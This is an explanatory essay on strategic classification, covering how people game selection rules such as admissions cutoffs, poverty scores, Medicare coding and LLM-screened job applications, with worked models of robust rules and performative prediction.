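# Strategic classification: how people respond to selection rules, and why this makes the rules hard to regulate

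## What is a selection rule, and what does it mean to respond to one?

Strategic classification is the study of selection rules and how people adapt to them. A selection rule uses a person's recorded features to decide whether to accept or reject them. A feature, which statisticians call a covariate, is any recorded characteristic used in the decision, such as income, a test score or the number of credit cards someone holds. Banks use selection rules for loans, employers for job applications, universities for places and public agencies for benefits. The decision maker is whoever sets the rule. An agent is a person who is subject to the rule and can change their features with some effort or expense. The field belongs partly to machine learning and partly to economics, and it starts from the fact that people change what they do when a decision depends on it.

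College admissions are the standard example. *Causal Strategic Learning with Competitive Selection* (Vo, Aadil and colleagues, 2024) uses a version with two features. A college wants students who will earn good grades there, so it predicts those grades from each applicant's high-school grade average and score on the SAT, an American admissions test. It publishes the formula for transparency, and applicants read it and decide where to put their effort.

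An agent's strategic response is the change they make to their features because of the rule. Most of the theory assumes a best response, the one that leaves the agent best off after costs. In the survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (2025), Podimata writes the agent's calculation as value minus manipulation cost. The value is what the agent gains from the decision that the new features bring, and the manipulation cost is the money, time or effort that the change takes.

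An invented case shows how this works. The college multiplies high-school grades by 0.5 and the test score by 0.5, and adds the two to get its prediction. One unit of effort on schoolwork raises the grades by one unit, and one unit of test preparation does the same for the test score. Effort gets more tiring the more of it an applicant puts in, so let the cost of each activity be half the square of the effort, and let the applicant value each unit of predicted college grades at one. With *g* for effort on schoolwork and *t* for effort on the test, the applicant wants to make

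0.5*g* + 0.5*t* − ½(*g*² + *t*²)

as large as possible. The answer is *g* = 0.5 and *t* = 0.5, so effort equals weight. If the college doubled the weight on the test, applicants would prepare for it twice as hard. Vo and colleagues derive the general form of this result, for any number of features, some easier to move than others.

The applicant's predicted college grades have now risen by 0.5, half from schoolwork and half from test preparation. But suppose that only high-school grades affect college grades, and that 0.5 is the right weight for them. Then the student's actual college grades rise by 0.25, half the predicted gain. The college gave weight to the test because, in its old records, students with high scores later did well in college. Perhaps a comfortable home helped them with both. This would be confounding, in which a hidden common cause makes a feature and an outcome move together.

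The test preparation in this example is gaming, a response that changes the record but not the outcome the decision maker cares about. The schoolwork is improvement, which changes both. The grade average is a causal feature, which affects the outcome when it changes, and the test score is a proxy feature, which is only correlated with the outcome. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) reserves the word "gaming" for methods that are neither dishonest nor against the rules. Here the word also covers forging a transcript, because in either case the college admits someone based on a number that has become less informative.

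A college cannot simply sort its features into good ones and bad ones, because the action behind a number matters and the decision maker usually sees only the number. Class rank looks like a respectable academic measure, but in Podimata's example of gaming, an applicant raises it by switching schools. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, describe a teacher who grades on a test and on homework. Studying raises both scores, cheating raises the test score, and looking up answers online raises the homework score. The teacher sees only the two scores and cannot tell which activity produced them. Even "test preparation" is too coarse a label, since the testing expert Daniel Koretz, whom Kleinberg and Raghavan quote, distinguishes seven kinds. Supporters of high-stakes tests want to see three of them: working more effectively, teaching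 more and working harder. The other four are reallocation, alignment, coaching and cheating.

### Who moves first

The order of events matters as much as the incentives. The decision maker first commits to a rule and announces it, without knowing any particular applicant's features. Agents, who know their own features, look at the rule and respond. The decision maker then applies the rule to the features as they now stand. The outcome comes last, sometimes years later, and is usually observed only for the people who were selected. A college, for example, never finds out how the applicants it rejected would have done there.

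Economists call this kind of game a Stackelberg game. One player, the leader, commits to a move, and the other, the follower, sees it before replying. In *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, Brückner and Scheffer (2011) have the leader work out the follower's best reply to every possible move, then pick the move that leaves the leader best off after that reply. Because this method, backward induction, allows for the follower's reaction to the rule, going first need not be a handicap.

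Hardt and colleagues model this calculation as a game between a decision maker, called Jury, and an agent, called Contestant. Acceptance counts as +1 and rejection as −1, so getting in is worth 2. Changing features lowers Contestant's payoff, so Contestant does it only if the smallest reduction needed to reach an acceptable record is less than 2. Suppose a college admits everyone who scores 70 or more on a single scale, and each extra point lowers an applicant's payoff by 0.2. Gaining ten points then lowers it by exactly 2. An applicant at 65 gains five points and gets in. An applicant at 55 would need fifteen, which would lower their payoff by more than a place is worth, so they leave their score unchanged. Applicants who already have 70 also have no reason to change theirs. The announced cutoff, the score the rule requires, is 70. The effective cutoff, the lowest original score from which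 an agent can profitably reach it, is about 60.

Suppose the college wants applicants who would have scored at least 70 without responding to the cutoff. It can predict that applicants will raise their scores by up to ten points to get in, and so announce a cutoff of about 80. To do this, it needs to know how hard it is to gain a point, but not where any particular applicant started. This is a simple example of a strategy-robust rule, which the decision maker chooses by predicting how agents will respond to it. The drawback is that an applicant who starts at 72, whom the college wants, now has to gain eight points to be admitted.

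This analysis holds only if the college keeps the cutoff it announced. If it could change the cutoff after seeing the scores, applicants would have to guess the cutoff, and the college would have to guess what they had guessed. That situation can also be modeled, as a game in which both sides choose at the same time without knowing the other's choice. Brückner and Scheffer object that this model requires whoever responds to the rule to have no information about it, while a spammer who can test messages on a spam filter soon learns a lot about the filter.

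The arithmetic also assumes that every applicant pays the same price per point, that the college knows this price, and that applicants know the rule and calculate correctly. Podimata acknowledges that people rarely have full information about the real rules they face. Some current work drops the assumption that people calculate perfectly. One example is *Beyond Rational Illusion*, a 2026 paper on "behaviorally realistic" strategic classification.

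### The assumption behind learned rules

The weights in a formula like the college's often come from a classifier, a program that learns to sort cases into classes from past cases with known outcomes. Training a classifier relies on the assumption that new cases come from the same distribution as the old ones. For the college, this means that next year's applicants will be much the same mix of people as last year's, with the same links between their records and how they turn out. Using the classifier must therefore not change the data. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, observe that until recently the theoretical foundations of machine learning did not allow for such feedback. This omission does no harm when a program sorts photographs of galaxies, because galaxies do not change in response to how they are classified.

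Applicants respond to selection rules. Hardt and colleagues open with the finding that a child's success at school correlates strongly with the number of books in the parents' household. In theory, that makes the number of books a valuable feature for an admissions office, at least until parents hear about it. Books are fairly cheap, and a family can buy many it doesn't read before the application is due. The original correlation was sound, but it held among families who had bought books for their own reasons, and an admissions rule based on it would give them a new reason to buy books.

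When people respond to a selection rule, the rule itself changes the data it is applied to. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues explain in *Adversarial Classification* (2004) that standard methods for handling stale models allow the data to change over time, but not in response to the classifier. The common remedy is to refit the rule every year on fresh data, and under some conditions this process settles down, but it may settle on a poor rule. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe rules that are optimal for the data their own use has produced, even though some other rule would do better. Nobody notices because nobody has data from a world in which that other rule was in force.

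### From monetary policy to machine learning

Economists encountered this problem long before computer scientists did. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner trace it to Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that an economic forecast published with enough authority would alter the economy and so invalidate itself. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a published forecast can still be accurate. If the quantity being forecast lies between fixed limits, as a candidate's share of the vote does, and varies continuously with the published forecast, then at least one forecast will come true after publication.

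The best-known statement of the difficulty is Goodhart's law, which is that a statistical regularity collapses when a government relies on it for purposes of control. The popular version, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a goal, is a paraphrase. Around 1970 the economist Charles Goodhart was at the Bank of England, estimating how much money people in Britain would want to hold at given incomes and interest rates. The relationship looked stable, and the Bank used it as one argument for lifting its direct controls on bank credit in 1971. Within a couple of years the relationship had broken down for broad money, the measure the Bank preferred. Goodhart (1997), in *Whither Now?*, recalls that the measure a central bank had chosen as its indicator was almost always the one that failed worst, and that this happened in most developed countries. He stated the law in what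 he calls a "jocular footnote" at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in 1975.

The British episode is not clear-cut evidence for Goodhart's law, because its cause is disputed. Critics blamed loose monetary policy. Goodhart thinks much of the explanation lay in the change of regime, which encouraged banks to compete for deposits by offering much better interest rates. If he is right, the banks were responding to a new rule, and the old relationship had described how they behaved under the previous one.

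Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), turned that kind of explanation into a general argument. He reasoned that an econometric model summarises decisions people have made. Those decisions depend on what people expect, and a change of policy changes what they expect, so it also changes the model. A model can therefore forecast the next few quarters well and still be useless for comparing policies, because good forecasts under the old policy don't show how people will behave under a new one. One of his examples is an income tax surcharge that the government openly describes as temporary. People immediately spend a larger share of their after-tax income, so a model that takes the old share as fixed goes wrong.

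Lucas also made a constructive point that people quote less often. He argued that responses to a series of unexplained decisions are unpredictable even in principle, but that an analyst has some hope of predicting the response to a clearly announced change of rule. He concluded that policy makers who want to forecast how citizens will react must tell them what the rule is. The leader in a Stackelberg game is in much the same position.

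Computer scientists came to the problem through spam. Early filters worked well until senders learned to add innocent words and break up incriminating ones with punctuation. In 2004, Dalvi and colleagues modelled this as a game in which each changed feature is a burden to the spammer, who stops when the total burden exceeds the gain from getting through. In 2011, Brückner and Scheffer had the filter's designer move first. They also pointed out that the two sides' interests are rarely exact opposites, since a fraudster wants to make a profit, not to make the email provider fail.

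With school admissions the opposition weakens further, since a good student and a good college both gain when the college admits the student. Hardt and colleagues built their game around such cases, and Podimata credits them with introducing the problem of "strategic classification". But they scored Jury on whether it classified Contestant correctly by its original features. Under this scoring, every change of features counts as a nuisance, even one that comes from a year of hard study.

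Kleinberg and Raghavan objected that a rule nobody can influence is safe from gaming but also gives nobody a reason to improve. This opened a second line of work, and Podimata now sorts the literature by three concerns. Research on robustness examines how accurate a rule can stay when agents game it. Research on improvement examines which rules lead people to put effort into things that matter. To design such rules, the decision maker has to know which features are causal. Research on fairness examines who ends up worse off when agents differ in how easily they can change and how well they understand the rule.

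Many papers fall under more than one of these. *Desirable Effort Fairness and Optimality Trade-offs in Strategic Learning* (2025), for instance, studies how a decision maker can give different groups equitable incentives to improve, and how much accuracy or profit the decision maker gives up to do so. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) adds the risk of an audit to what a model should include.

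## Do people change their records when a real rule is at stake?

Models of strategic classification assume that people respond to rules, but computer scientists have mostly not tested how often people do so in practice. Xie, Rauch and Zhang (2025), in *How Strategic Agents Respond*, call it an open question how well the best-response model fits reality. They point out that researchers in the field check their methods on fixed datasets or on responses simulated with preset formulas. Economists have better evidence from studies of exams, welfare programs, health insurance and university admissions. In much of this evidence, someone other than the person described in the record changed it.

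### Bunching at a cutoff

Researchers can rarely watch anyone alter a record, but they often have a large file of scores and the cutoff that applied to them. In a big population, the number of people at each score should rise or fall gradually, because ability and poverty don't change abruptly at the number an official picked. If there are far more people than expected just on the favorable side of the cutoff, and too few just on the other side, somebody has probably moved them. Economists call this pile-up bunching.

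New York's high school exams are a good example of people changing records when a real rule is at stake. During the 2000s, the state's public school students had to pass Regents Examinations in five core subjects to graduate. On a scale of 0 to 100, a score of 65 counted toward the standard diploma, and 55 was enough for a lower one that the state was phasing out. Teachers at the student's own school marked the papers. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Education, students were five times as likely to get a 65 as a 64 in English, and 14 times as likely in history.

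Dee, Dobbie and colleagues (2019), in *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation*, turned such spikes into an estimate of how many scores teachers had inflated. They first marked off a window of scores that a teacher could plausibly have pushed over the line. For the 65 cutoff it began at 60, because the state required schools to re-mark math and science papers that scored between 60 and 64. It usually ended at the pass mark, or a little above it in English, where one more essay point typically adds four points to the final score. Dee and colleagues then fitted a smooth curve to the number of papers at every score outside the window and used it to predict how many there should have been inside. The shortfall below the pass mark and the surplus at or just above it are two measures of the same thing, so they averaged them:

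inflated papers = ½ × (shortfall below the pass mark + surplus at or just above it)

Suppose the curve predicts 100 papers at each score from 60 to 65, but the file has 50 at each score from 60 to 64 and 350 at 65, the pass mark. Then 250 papers are missing below the pass mark and there are 250 extra at it, so teachers inflated 250. That is half of the papers that would have narrowly failed, or 42% of the 600 in the window. The real file had about 1.6 million core exams from 2004 to 2010. Dee and colleagues estimated that teachers had inflated 5.7% of all the papers and 43.9% of those in the windows around the two cutoffs.

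A spike can appear without any manipulation. Some final scores are more common because two raw marks convert to them, and students who fail narrowly may retake the exam until they pass. Dee and colleagues adjusted for the first problem and avoided the second by counting only first attempts. Students also could not have aimed for exactly 65, because only the graders had the chart that converts raw marks into final scores. New York City's younger pupils also took state tests with important cutoffs, but the state marked those tests centrally, and the scores showed no spike at the cutoff.

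The most convincing evidence came when the marking rules changed. In February 2011 the *Wall Street Journal* published an exposé, and that May the state told schools to stop re-marking papers that had narrowly failed. The share of papers near the 65 mark that teachers inflated fell from between 62% and 73% in June 2010, depending on the group of schools, to between 13% and 17% a year later. In 2012 some schools sent their papers to central sites, where teachers from other schools marked them. Inflation fell to almost nothing in those schools but stayed at about 12% in the schools that still did their own marking. By June 2013 every high school in the city used central marking and the spike had gone. We can't tell whether central marking would have been enough without the earlier ban, because no school tried it alone.

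A bunching analysis detects only score inflation that is greater near the cutoff than elsewhere. It misses the inflation when a teacher gives every student three extra points, because this shifts the whole curve without changing its shape. It also doesn't show who changed the scores, so researchers need other evidence for that.

### When someone else changes the record

Dee and colleagues found little evidence that self-interest explains why New York's teachers inflated scores, even though officials judged schools partly on their pass rates. Teachers inflated 60% of the papers near the cutoffs in 2001 and 2002, before the federal and city systems for rating schools began, and 42% between 2008 and 2010, when both were running. In a randomized experiment, teachers inflated 41% of the papers near the cutoffs in schools offered staff bonuses that depended partly on Regents results, compared with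 44% in schools without bonuses.

The researchers concluded that teachers mostly wanted to spare students the consequences of narrowly failing, and that doing so had become a norm. Within a school, inflation persisted in subjects where the same teachers stayed on, but past inflation hardly predicted later inflation where the staff had changed completely. Their case rests partly on ruling out other explanations, because the data do not identify who marked which paper.

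Students whose scores teachers had inflated were about 17 percentage points more likely to graduate, but about 10 points less likely to meet the requirements for the advanced diploma. Dee and colleagues think that some of these students would otherwise have gone back over the introductory material and learned it properly. The researchers could not track the students into college or work.

This fits poorly with the standard model, in which an agent weighs their own gain from manipulation against the effort or money it takes them. In New York, the teacher did the work for the student's benefit. Even a careful estimate of how hard it is for a student to gain a point would have led a rule designer to the wrong prediction.

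Intermediaries worked on a much larger scale in Colombia's poverty scoring system. In the 1990s the government set up a census of the poor called SISBEN. Interviewers recorded each family's housing, utilities, schooling, income and household members, and a formula turned the answers into a score from 0 for the poorest to 100. Urban families who scored 47 or less could get subsidized health insurance, and later other benefits. In *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, Camacho and Conover (2011) found a sharp drop in the number of people just above the cutoff. The drop emerged when the government released the formula to local officials.

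Until 1997 many Colombians thought that an interview was enough to qualify, and many local politicians arranged a burst of interviews around elections, which was strategic but not necessarily corrupt. Some time after July 1997 the government explained the formula to municipal administrators in a presentation and a pamphlet. The drop at 47 appeared in 1998 and grew over the following years. Camacho and Conover considered whether the 1999 recession had caused it by making more people poor, but an increase in poverty would not produce a sudden drop at 47. They also calculated scores from national household surveys, in which people had nothing to gain from a low score, and found no such drop, even in 2003.

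The clearest evidence of manipulation points to municipal offices. One municipality recorded interviews with about 45,000 people on a single day. They lived in different neighborhoods, yet all of them had a score of 31 and the same answers about schooling, earnings and possessions. Across the country, Camacho and Conover flagged about 415,000 people with suspiciously similar answers. Of these, 97% fell below the cutoff, compared with only half of the respondents in a representative survey from 1993. Some families had probably also learned what to tell the interviewer, and there were stories of people hiding their possessions or borrowing children for the visit.

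When Camacho and Conover recalculated the scores from the recorded answers, they mostly got the official scores back. So whoever did this had usually changed the answers and let the computer program calculate the score. The jump at 47 was also larger where the previous mayoral election had been close, but only in the six months before a vote. There was no such link in the same months of the year before.

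Camacho and Conover make a "back of the envelope" estimate that about three million people had their scores changed between 1994 and 2003, equal to about a third of those who should have qualified. They cannot tell from their data who altered any particular record, or how needy the families who benefited were. If those families were poor and the formula had missed them, the tampering may have done some good. The government began a second census in 2003 with a new formula, which it kept secret. Camacho and Conover cite research from 2008 that found manipulation in that census too, this time by individuals.

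Researchers can't use bunching to detect changed records when a rule has no cutoff. Medicare, the American public health insurance program mainly for people over 65, lets its members choose a private plan, and the government pays the plan more for members whose recorded diagnoses make them look expensive to treat. This rule sets payments rather than accepting or rejecting people, but it creates the same temptation to change records. In *Upcoding*, Geruso and Layton (2020) compared the private plans with traditional fee-for-service Medicare, where diagnoses do not affect most payments to doctors and hospitals. They found that members of private plans had risk scores 6% to 16% higher than the same people would have had under fee-for-service. They estimate that the difference costs the public billions of dollars.

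That comparison shows that the payment rule changes what goes into the record, but not which record is more accurate. A doctor with no financial reason to record every condition may leave some out, so part of the gap could be real illness that goes unrecorded in fee-for-service Medicare. The gap would still distort payments, because the private plan collects more for a patient who is no sicker.

Intermediaries have an advantage over the people being assessed because they can reuse what they learn about the formula. A family answers the census once and a student sits each exam a few times, while an official or an insurer handles thousands of records. Each record can take very little effort, as it must have for whoever produced 45,000 interviews in a day.

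### When the applicant responds

In Texas, families themselves made considerable sacrifices in response to a selection rule. Starting in 1998, the state guaranteed a place at any of its public universities to every student who graduated in the top tenth of their high school class. *Jockeying for position* (Cullen, Long and Reback, 2013) explains that a student could improve their chances by choosing a school with weaker classmates.

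Students who move to a school where the top tenth is easier to reach don't create a spike in the data, because a tenth of every class is in the top tenth whatever anyone does. Cullen and colleagues therefore followed six cohorts of students from eighth to tenth grade, three from before the change and three from after. They ranked each high school by how good a student had to be to reach its top tenth, and fixed the ranking at its level in the first cohort, so that any later shift toward easier schools would reflect students' choices rather than changes in the schools. They found such a shift, mainly in districts where students had several high schools to choose from.

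Few students could take advantage of the rule. About a third of the students in the last cohort Cullen and colleagues examined had a nearby school that would substantially raise their odds of reaching the top tenth, and about a quarter of that third were likely to apply to one of the state's two leading universities. At least 5% of this smaller group changed schools because of the rule, or roughly 140 students a year, which was too few to have much effect on the schools. Most of them went to the neighborhood high school with their friends instead of a competitive magnet school, which takes students from across a district.

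The study's design makes its estimate too low. Cullen and colleagues had to guess each student's chances from old test scores, while parents knew more. The researchers also could not identify families who had moved before eighth grade with the rule in mind. The rule mattered more over time, because automatic admissions at the University of Texas at Austin eventually passed 80% of all admissions and left few places for other applicants. In a separate survey of Texas students who were sophomores in 2002, 10% of those who had switched high schools by 2004 gave a better class rank as a reason.

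It is not obvious whether this counts as gaming. The move improves the student's rank but not their ability. But the state chose class rank to widen access to its universities, and a good student may help the other students at a weaker school. The move also pushes a student who was already at that school out of the top tenth.

### Job applications after AI writing tools

Anyone can write a cover letter, but cover letters were useful to employers because a good one took time. In Michael Spence's 1973 theory of signaling, an action that takes time, effort or money can reveal ability if it takes less from able people than from others. A programmer who understands a job can write a specific proposal for it more easily than one who doesn't, and so is more likely to write one. Here the strategic response makes the record more informative, which cannot happen in a model that treats every response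 as a nuisance.

In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) found this pattern in coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where employers post one-off jobs and workers reply with a short proposal and a price. They used a language model to grade how closely each proposal fitted the job, and click records to measure how long the worker had spent on it. Before AI writing tools spread, raising a proposal's fit by one standard deviation helped a worker's chances of being hired as much as cutting the price by $26, on bids that ran from $30 to $250. Employers had good reason to pay more for a close fit, because it reflected effort, and workers who made the effort were more likely to complete the job.

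Afterwards, employers' willingness to pay for a well-fitted proposal dropped sharply, and a better fit no longer predicted that the worker they hired would finish the job. In April 2023 the site had introduced its own AI tool for writing proposals. Among the proposals that workers wrote with it, the better-fitted ones had taken less effort.

These findings are observed, but the study's most striking numbers come from a simulation. Galdin and Silbert built a model of the market from data that predate the AI tools, then removed written proposals from it. Without proposals, employers hire the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often, and wages fall by 5%. Employers gain very slightly, because cheaper labor makes up for the loss of quality, so they may have little incentive to fix the problem.

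The simulation describes a market in which proposals carry no information and nothing replaces them. Galdin and Silbert estimate that ratings and other visible facts about a worker explain only about 3% of the variation in ability, so these would not fill the gap. A paid trial task might, but the simulation does not include one. It is also unclear how closely one site for short coding jobs resembles the market for permanent employment, where employers usually interview people.

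Many employers now also use language models to read applications, which gives applicants something new to respond to. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, took 2,245 human-written résumés from before generative AI was common, had several language models write their own versions, and then used the same models as screeners. Most of the models favored their own version over the human one, even when the researchers controlled for content quality. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the screener were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants who had written their own résumés. The gap was widest in business fields such as sales and accounting.

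If real screeners behave this way, an applicant's best response is to guess which model the employer uses and write the résumé with it. This would be pure gaming, because the applicant's qualifications would stay the same. But with some screeners, any AI tool might work. DeepSeek-V3 favored its own résumés over those of other models, while GPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 did not consistently favor either their own or another model's.

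Employers can reduce the bias fairly easily. Xu and colleagues told the screening model to ignore where a résumé came from, or had it vote alongside smaller models, and this cut its preference for its own writing over human writing by 17% to 63%. No employers took part in the experiment, and newer models have since replaced the ones it used. Some of the gains from writing tools also don't depend on an AI reader. Xu and colleagues cite Wiles and colleagues, who found that algorithmic help with résumés improved the writing and increased hiring. That is compatible with what happened on Freelancer.com, since a tool can help the people who have it while making everyone's writing less informative.

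Language models may also make it easier to work out what a rule rewards. In Colombia the bunching began only after officials received the formula. Xie and colleagues simulated 1,000 applicants in each of five settings, including hiring and loans, and asked GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 how each applicant should divide their effort, without showing them the rule. On average the applicants' scores still rose about as much as the standard best-response model predicted, and sometimes more, although the advice spread effort more evenly across features. Xie and colleagues had to assume how far each unit of effort would move each feature. But if the result carries over to real applicants, an unpublished formula gives less protection against gaming than it once did.

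### How common is gaming?

Strategic adaptation is, as Podimata writes, "extensively documented", but the documented cases are a poor guide to how common gaming is. Researchers look where there is a sharp cutoff, a large file of public data and some reason for suspicion, and a spike is easier to publish than a smooth curve. Less dramatic results are also published. Dee and colleagues cite a study of a teacher incentive program in Israel that found no effect on score manipulation, and one from Chicago that found manipulation in roughly 5% of elementary school classrooms.

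The choice of denominator can make the same behavior look common or rare. New York's teachers inflated 44% of the papers near a cutoff, or 6% of all papers. In Texas, Cullen and colleagues wrote in the abstract of a 2011 working paper that "as many as 25 percent" of students with motive and opportunity had changed school. The later version lowers this to at least 5%. It still includes a figure of about one quarter, but as the ratio of students who switched to students who would have applied to a leading university and been rejected. They warn against reading this ratio as a response rate, because nobody choosing a high school knows whether a university will reject them years later.

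The evidence can also understate how much people change their records. Bunching misses changes made away from the cutoff, and the Texas estimate is a lower bound. Three of the four older cases concern public programs whose records researchers could obtain, and the fourth, Medicare, also runs on public money. Private lenders and employers seldom share their records with researchers. However, people who don't know where a cutoff is can't deliberately stop just past it.

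Unlike a field experiment in Kenya, none of these studies randomly varied the selection rule. They are good evidence that gaming can happen on a large scale when someone has access to the record and an easy way to change it. Estimating how often that happens would require a sample of rules that researchers chose without already suspecting a problem.

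## How should a rule be set if people will respond to it?

In the basic model of strategic classification, an agent with features *x* who faces the rule *f* picks the new features *x′* that make

value of the decision *f*(*x′*) − *c*(*x*, *x′*)

as large as possible, where *c* is the manipulation cost. The decision maker, who moves first, announces the rule that makes the fewest mistakes after everyone has responded. In some versions, Podimata explains, the agent cares only about getting over a threshold. In others every extra point of score is worth something, as it would be if a higher score brought a larger loan.

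Take a lender that scores applicants from 0 to 1. Their true scores are spread evenly over that range, and people at 0.6 or above are qualified, meaning that they would repay. A loan is worth 1 to every applicant, and raising the recorded score by *d* costs 5*d*. An increase of 0.2 costs as much as the loan is worth, so nobody moves further than that. (Assume that people who would just break even do move.)

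If the lender ignores this and announces a cutoff of 0.6, everyone who started at 0.4 or above gets a loan. Out of every 100 applicants, 20 are unqualified people who have raised their scores to exactly 0.6. With a cutoff of 0.8, everyone who started at 0.6 or above gets a loan and nobody else does, so the lender makes no mistakes. But applicants who started between 0.6 and 0.8 now have to raise their scores to get a loan they already deserved. On average, doing so uses up half of what the loan is worth to them, and for someone at 0.6 it uses up all of it. Unqualified applicants don't raise their scores because 0.8 is out of their reach, so only qualified people game the more accurate rule.

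| Announced cutoff | Effective cutoff | Unqualified people accepted, per 100 applicants | Average cost to a qualified person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 20 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 10 | 0.06 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.25 |

The last column is the social burden, the cost qualified agents must incur to be accepted. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018) proves that, for a broad class of cost functions, the institution cannot become more accurate without increasing this burden. Groups for whom changing their records is more costly bear more of it.

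### Why retraining can stop short

A lender that doesn't know how much applicants can change their scores might refit the cutoff every year to the latest scores and repayments. We can assume, in this method's favor, that the lender also finds out whether the people it turned down would have repaid.

The cutoff starts at 0.6. In the first year's data, nobody scores between 0.4 and 0.6, and 20 in every 100 applicants score exactly 0.6. Almost none of those at 0.6 are good borrowers, so the refit moves the cutoff just past them, to 0.61 if scores have two decimals. A larger increase would turn away higher-scoring applicants who do repay. The next year, applicants with true scores between 0.41 and 0.61 gather at 0.61. A few of them are qualified, and each further increase in the cutoff adds some qualified people to the group and drops some unqualified ones.

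When the cutoff reaches 0.7, the crowd has true scores between 0.5 and 0.7, and half of them are qualified. According to that year's data, another increase would turn away at least as many good borrowers as bad ones. So the lender keeps the cutoff at 0.7 and still lends to 10 unqualified people in every 100 applicants. But it wrongly assumes that the crowd's scores would stay at 0.7. If it announced a cutoff of 0.8, only the qualified half would raise their scores to meet it.

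In 2020 Perdomo and co-authors gave this problem a general form under the name performative prediction. Write *D*(*θ*) for the data that appear when the rule *θ* is in force. A rule *θ*\* is performatively stable if no other rule would do better on the data that *θ*\* produces, that is, if

*θ*\* minimises loss(*θ*, *D*(*θ*\*)) over all rules *θ*.

To find the best rule, the decision maker has to judge each candidate rule on the data that rule would produce, and minimise loss(*θ*, *D*(*θ*)). The lender's cutoffs of 0.7 and 0.8 are both stable, so a lender that started at either would stay there, but 0.8 is the best rule.

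Perdomo and co-authors proved that, under certain conditions, retraining converges to a stable rule whose loss is close to the minimum. Podimata notes that their framework doesn't use the agents' utility functions and instead assumes that features shift smoothly as the rule changes. Responses to a cutoff are not smooth. An applicant at 0.45 raises her score by 0.2 to meet a cutoff of 0.65, but does nothing if the cutoff is 0.66. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) point out in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that in general a stable rule can be far from the best one, and they look for ways to minimise the loss directly.

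Repeated retraining may also never produce a stable rule. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, simulated a score built from three features, of which the most predictive was also the easiest to change. The ordinary method put nearly all the weight on that feature. Its squared error was 0.25 on the training data and about 4,200 once people had changed their features in response. Refitting the rule moved the weight to the other two features and gave an error of about 1,500, and the next refit moved the weight back. After a thousand rounds the weights were still shifting back and forth, with an error of about 8,400 in one round and 1,100 in the next. Each rule had looked accurate on the data used to train it. A rule that anticipated the responses had an error of about 7. They picked the settings to show how much damage manipulation can do, so these numbers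 are not typical.

### Why easily changed features lose weight

Most scores combine several features. Björkegren and colleagues work with a linear score, *α* + *β*′*x*, in which *α* is a starting value and *β* lists the weight on each feature. Their manipulation cost is quadratic, so each further change costs more than the last. The agent chooses *x′* to maximise

*α* + *β*′*x′* − ½(*x′* − *x*)′*C*(*x′* − *x*).

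The matrix *C* holds the costs. Its diagonal entries show how hard it is to change each feature, and the other entries allow a change in one feature to make another easier or harder to change. At the best response, the last bit of change adds exactly as much to the score as it costs, which means that *β* = *C*(*x′* − *x*). Rearranging gives

*x′* = *x* + *C*⁻¹*β*.

When changing one feature doesn't affect the cost of changing another, people change each feature by its weight divided by its cost. In the earlier college example both costs were 1, so the effort put into each feature equalled its weight.

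Easily changed features lose weight because people differ in how easily they can change them, and the decision maker can't tell whether a high value is natural or the result of gaming. If everyone had the same *C*, all the scores would rise by the same amount, and the decision maker could subtract the rise from *α* and leave the weights alone.

One feature is enough to show the effect. Let the outcome equal the feature plus some noise, so that the right weight would be 1 if nobody responded, and let the feature have a variance of 1. Half the population cannot change it, and the other half raise it by twice the weight. With a weight of 1, half the scores go up by 2 and half stay where they are. Lowering *α* by 1 corrects the average, but every individual score is still off by 1 in one direction or the other. For any weight *β*, the average squared error, leaving out the noise, is

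(1 − *β*)² + *β*⁴.

The first term is the decision maker's loss from underusing the feature, and the second is the damage from gaming. The total is 1 at a weight of 1 and reaches its minimum of 0.29 at a weight of 0.59.

Retraining does settle in this example, at a weight of 0.68 and an error of 0.32. This weight is too high because each refit treats the existing amount of gaming as fixed, and so leaves out the benefit of discouraging it. Even a decision maker who found the best weight, 0.59, would move away from it by retraining, because an ordinary refit on the data produced under that weight gives about 0.74. Björkegren and colleagues warn that, in general, ordinary training on data from a strategy-robust rule may lead away from that rule.

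When a strategy-robust rule uses several features, it shifts weight toward the ones that are harder to change. In another of their simulations, one feature predicted the outcome better and the other was eight times as hard to change. As manipulation became easier overall, the strategy-robust rule shifted weight to the second feature. LASSO, a standard technique that shrinks weights to avoid fitting chance patterns, dropped that feature first because it weights features by how well they predicted the outcome in the old data.

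However, a feature may deserve more weight when the people who find it easy to change also tend to have better outcomes, as in Spence's theory of signaling. Real scoring rules are also often not linear. Björkegren and colleagues reply in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), an earlier version of their paper, that people's beliefs about a complicated rule may still be close to linear.

### When can the best rule be computed?

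If there are many possible records, the decision maker can't test every rule, and how hard the search is depends on the cost function. Hardt and colleagues proved that it is easy when costs are separable, which means that they have the form

*c*(*x*, *x′*) = max{0, *c*₂(*x′*) − *c*₁(*x*)}.

In the simplest case, every record has a price, and moving to a higher-priced record costs the difference. A family with 50 books that wants 100 pays for the extra 50, whatever else is in its record. Anyone who can afford an acceptable record can also afford the cheapest acceptable one, so the decision maker loses nothing by accepting every record at or above that price. The decision maker therefore has to find only one number, the cutoff price. The algorithm takes possible cutoffs from a sample of past cases, counts the mistakes each would cause after people respond, and keeps the one with the fewest.

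This method runs quickly even when the true pattern of who is qualified is too complicated for a computer to learn efficiently. The resulting rule performs nearly as well as any rule could when people respond to it, but it may still perform poorly. If the difficulty of obtaining a record has little to do with merit, no cutoff based on that difficulty will separate good applicants from bad ones.

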